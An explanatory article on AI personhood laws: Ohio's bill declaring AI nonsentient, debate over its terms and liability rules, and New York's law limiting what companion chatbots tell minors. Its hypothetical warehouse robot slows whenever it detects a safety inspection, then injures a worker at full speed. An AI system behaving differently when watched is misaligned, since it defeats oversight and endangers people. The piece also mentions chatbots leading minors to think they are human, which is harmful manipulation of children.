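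*What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (Evans, 2025) reports that Claggett told reporters he wants to define "what will forever and always be non-sentient". He believes that humans differ fundamentally from any synthetic intelligence because God made them in his image, and he compares an AI to a donkey that can speak but is still not human. On this view, no behaviour could count as evidence of sentience. He also wants courts to find that "the human is responsible", not a machine that somebody hid behind. The bill's ban on marrying an AI drew ridicule, but he told WVXU's *AI in high schools, in identity theft and in porn* (2026) that the bill is more about keeping AI from becoming embedded in financial and legal decisions.

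Most of the criticism at the bill's committee hearing concerned other clauses. TechNet, an industry group whose members include leading AI firms, called the liability rules an "existential risk" for developers and said that product liability law already covers defective design. Cory Scott, who heads a cybersecurity centre at Cleveland State University, supported the bill's aims and replied that product liability law generally does not cover software, because software is not tangible property. Both thought the bill's definition of AI was too broad, and Scott noted that it would include spellcheckers and satellite navigation.

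Scott also wanted the bill to say "consciousness" instead of "sentience", because animals are sentient but nobody treats them as rational decision-makers. In his view "consciousness" conveys "autonomy, reflective thought, self-awareness". The change would make the clause harder to apply, because these three properties can occur separately and a court would be unsure which of them the legislature had denied.

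A more basic objection is that the declaration that every AI system is nonsentient could be false. Whether a system is conscious, or has a model of itself, is a question of fact, and a vote cannot change the answer. Idaho's law, whether or not it is wise, avoids this problem because it only determines what the state will recognise. If researchers one day agreed on a test for conscious experience and some system passed it, a judge in Ohio would still have to treat that system as nonsentient until the legislature changed the law.

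A defender of the bill could answer that statutes often treat something as true for legal purposes without claiming that it is, and that this bill's declaration applies only to Ohio law. Courts also need to decide cases now. Without the declaration, a company might try to turn an ordinary injury claim into a trial about machine consciousness, with expert witnesses who rely on incompatible theories.

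That concern is real, but the rest of the bill already addresses it. Even without the words on sentience, consciousness and self-awareness, an AI system still could not be a person, marry, own property or bear liability under the bill. For extra certainty, legislators could add that liability does not depend on whether an AI system is conscious. Courts would then not need to hear experts on that question, and no scientific discovery could make the provision untrue.

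The declaration might obstruct the liability rules. Suppose a warehouse robot slows down whenever it detects a safety inspection and later injures a worker at full speed. The worker's lawyer would want to prove that the robot could tell inspections from ordinary shifts, which would be strong evidence of a defective design. The manufacturer might object that an Ohio court may not consider an AI system to be self-aware, and cite the EU's Code of Practice, which counts recognising a test as self-reasoning. A judge would probably reject the objection, since "similar traits of living beings" suggests something closer to consciousness, but a definition of self-awareness would have prevented the argument.

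On 9 November 2026 the bill was still in the House technology committee, which Claggett chairs. He said none of the committee's AI bills was ready for a vote, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*. Lawmakers had until mid-December to pass the bills.

### A rule about what a chatbot says

A New York law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026 restricts what companion chatbots can say to minors, without requiring anyone to decide what an AI system is. A companion chatbot may not produce content that could lead a minor to believe it "is human, alive, or experiences human emotions", according to Khaleej Times' *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots* (2026). Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* reports that the state attorney general can sue over violations from 1 January.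 People will dispute borderline remarks such as "I'm glad you came back", and Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum has criticised several of the law's categories as broadly worded or undefined. But the evidence would be the conversation itself, so a court can read the transcript and judge what a fourteen-year-old might reasonably conclude from it.

The rule applies whether or not the chatbot's statement is true, which is sensible for a law that protects children from manipulation. It may also affect research, because the simplest way for a company to comply is to train its models to deny having feelings. Experiments on concept insertion suggest that such training can also hide what a model can detect about its own processing. A denial from such a model would reflect its training and give researchers very little evidence about its internal states.
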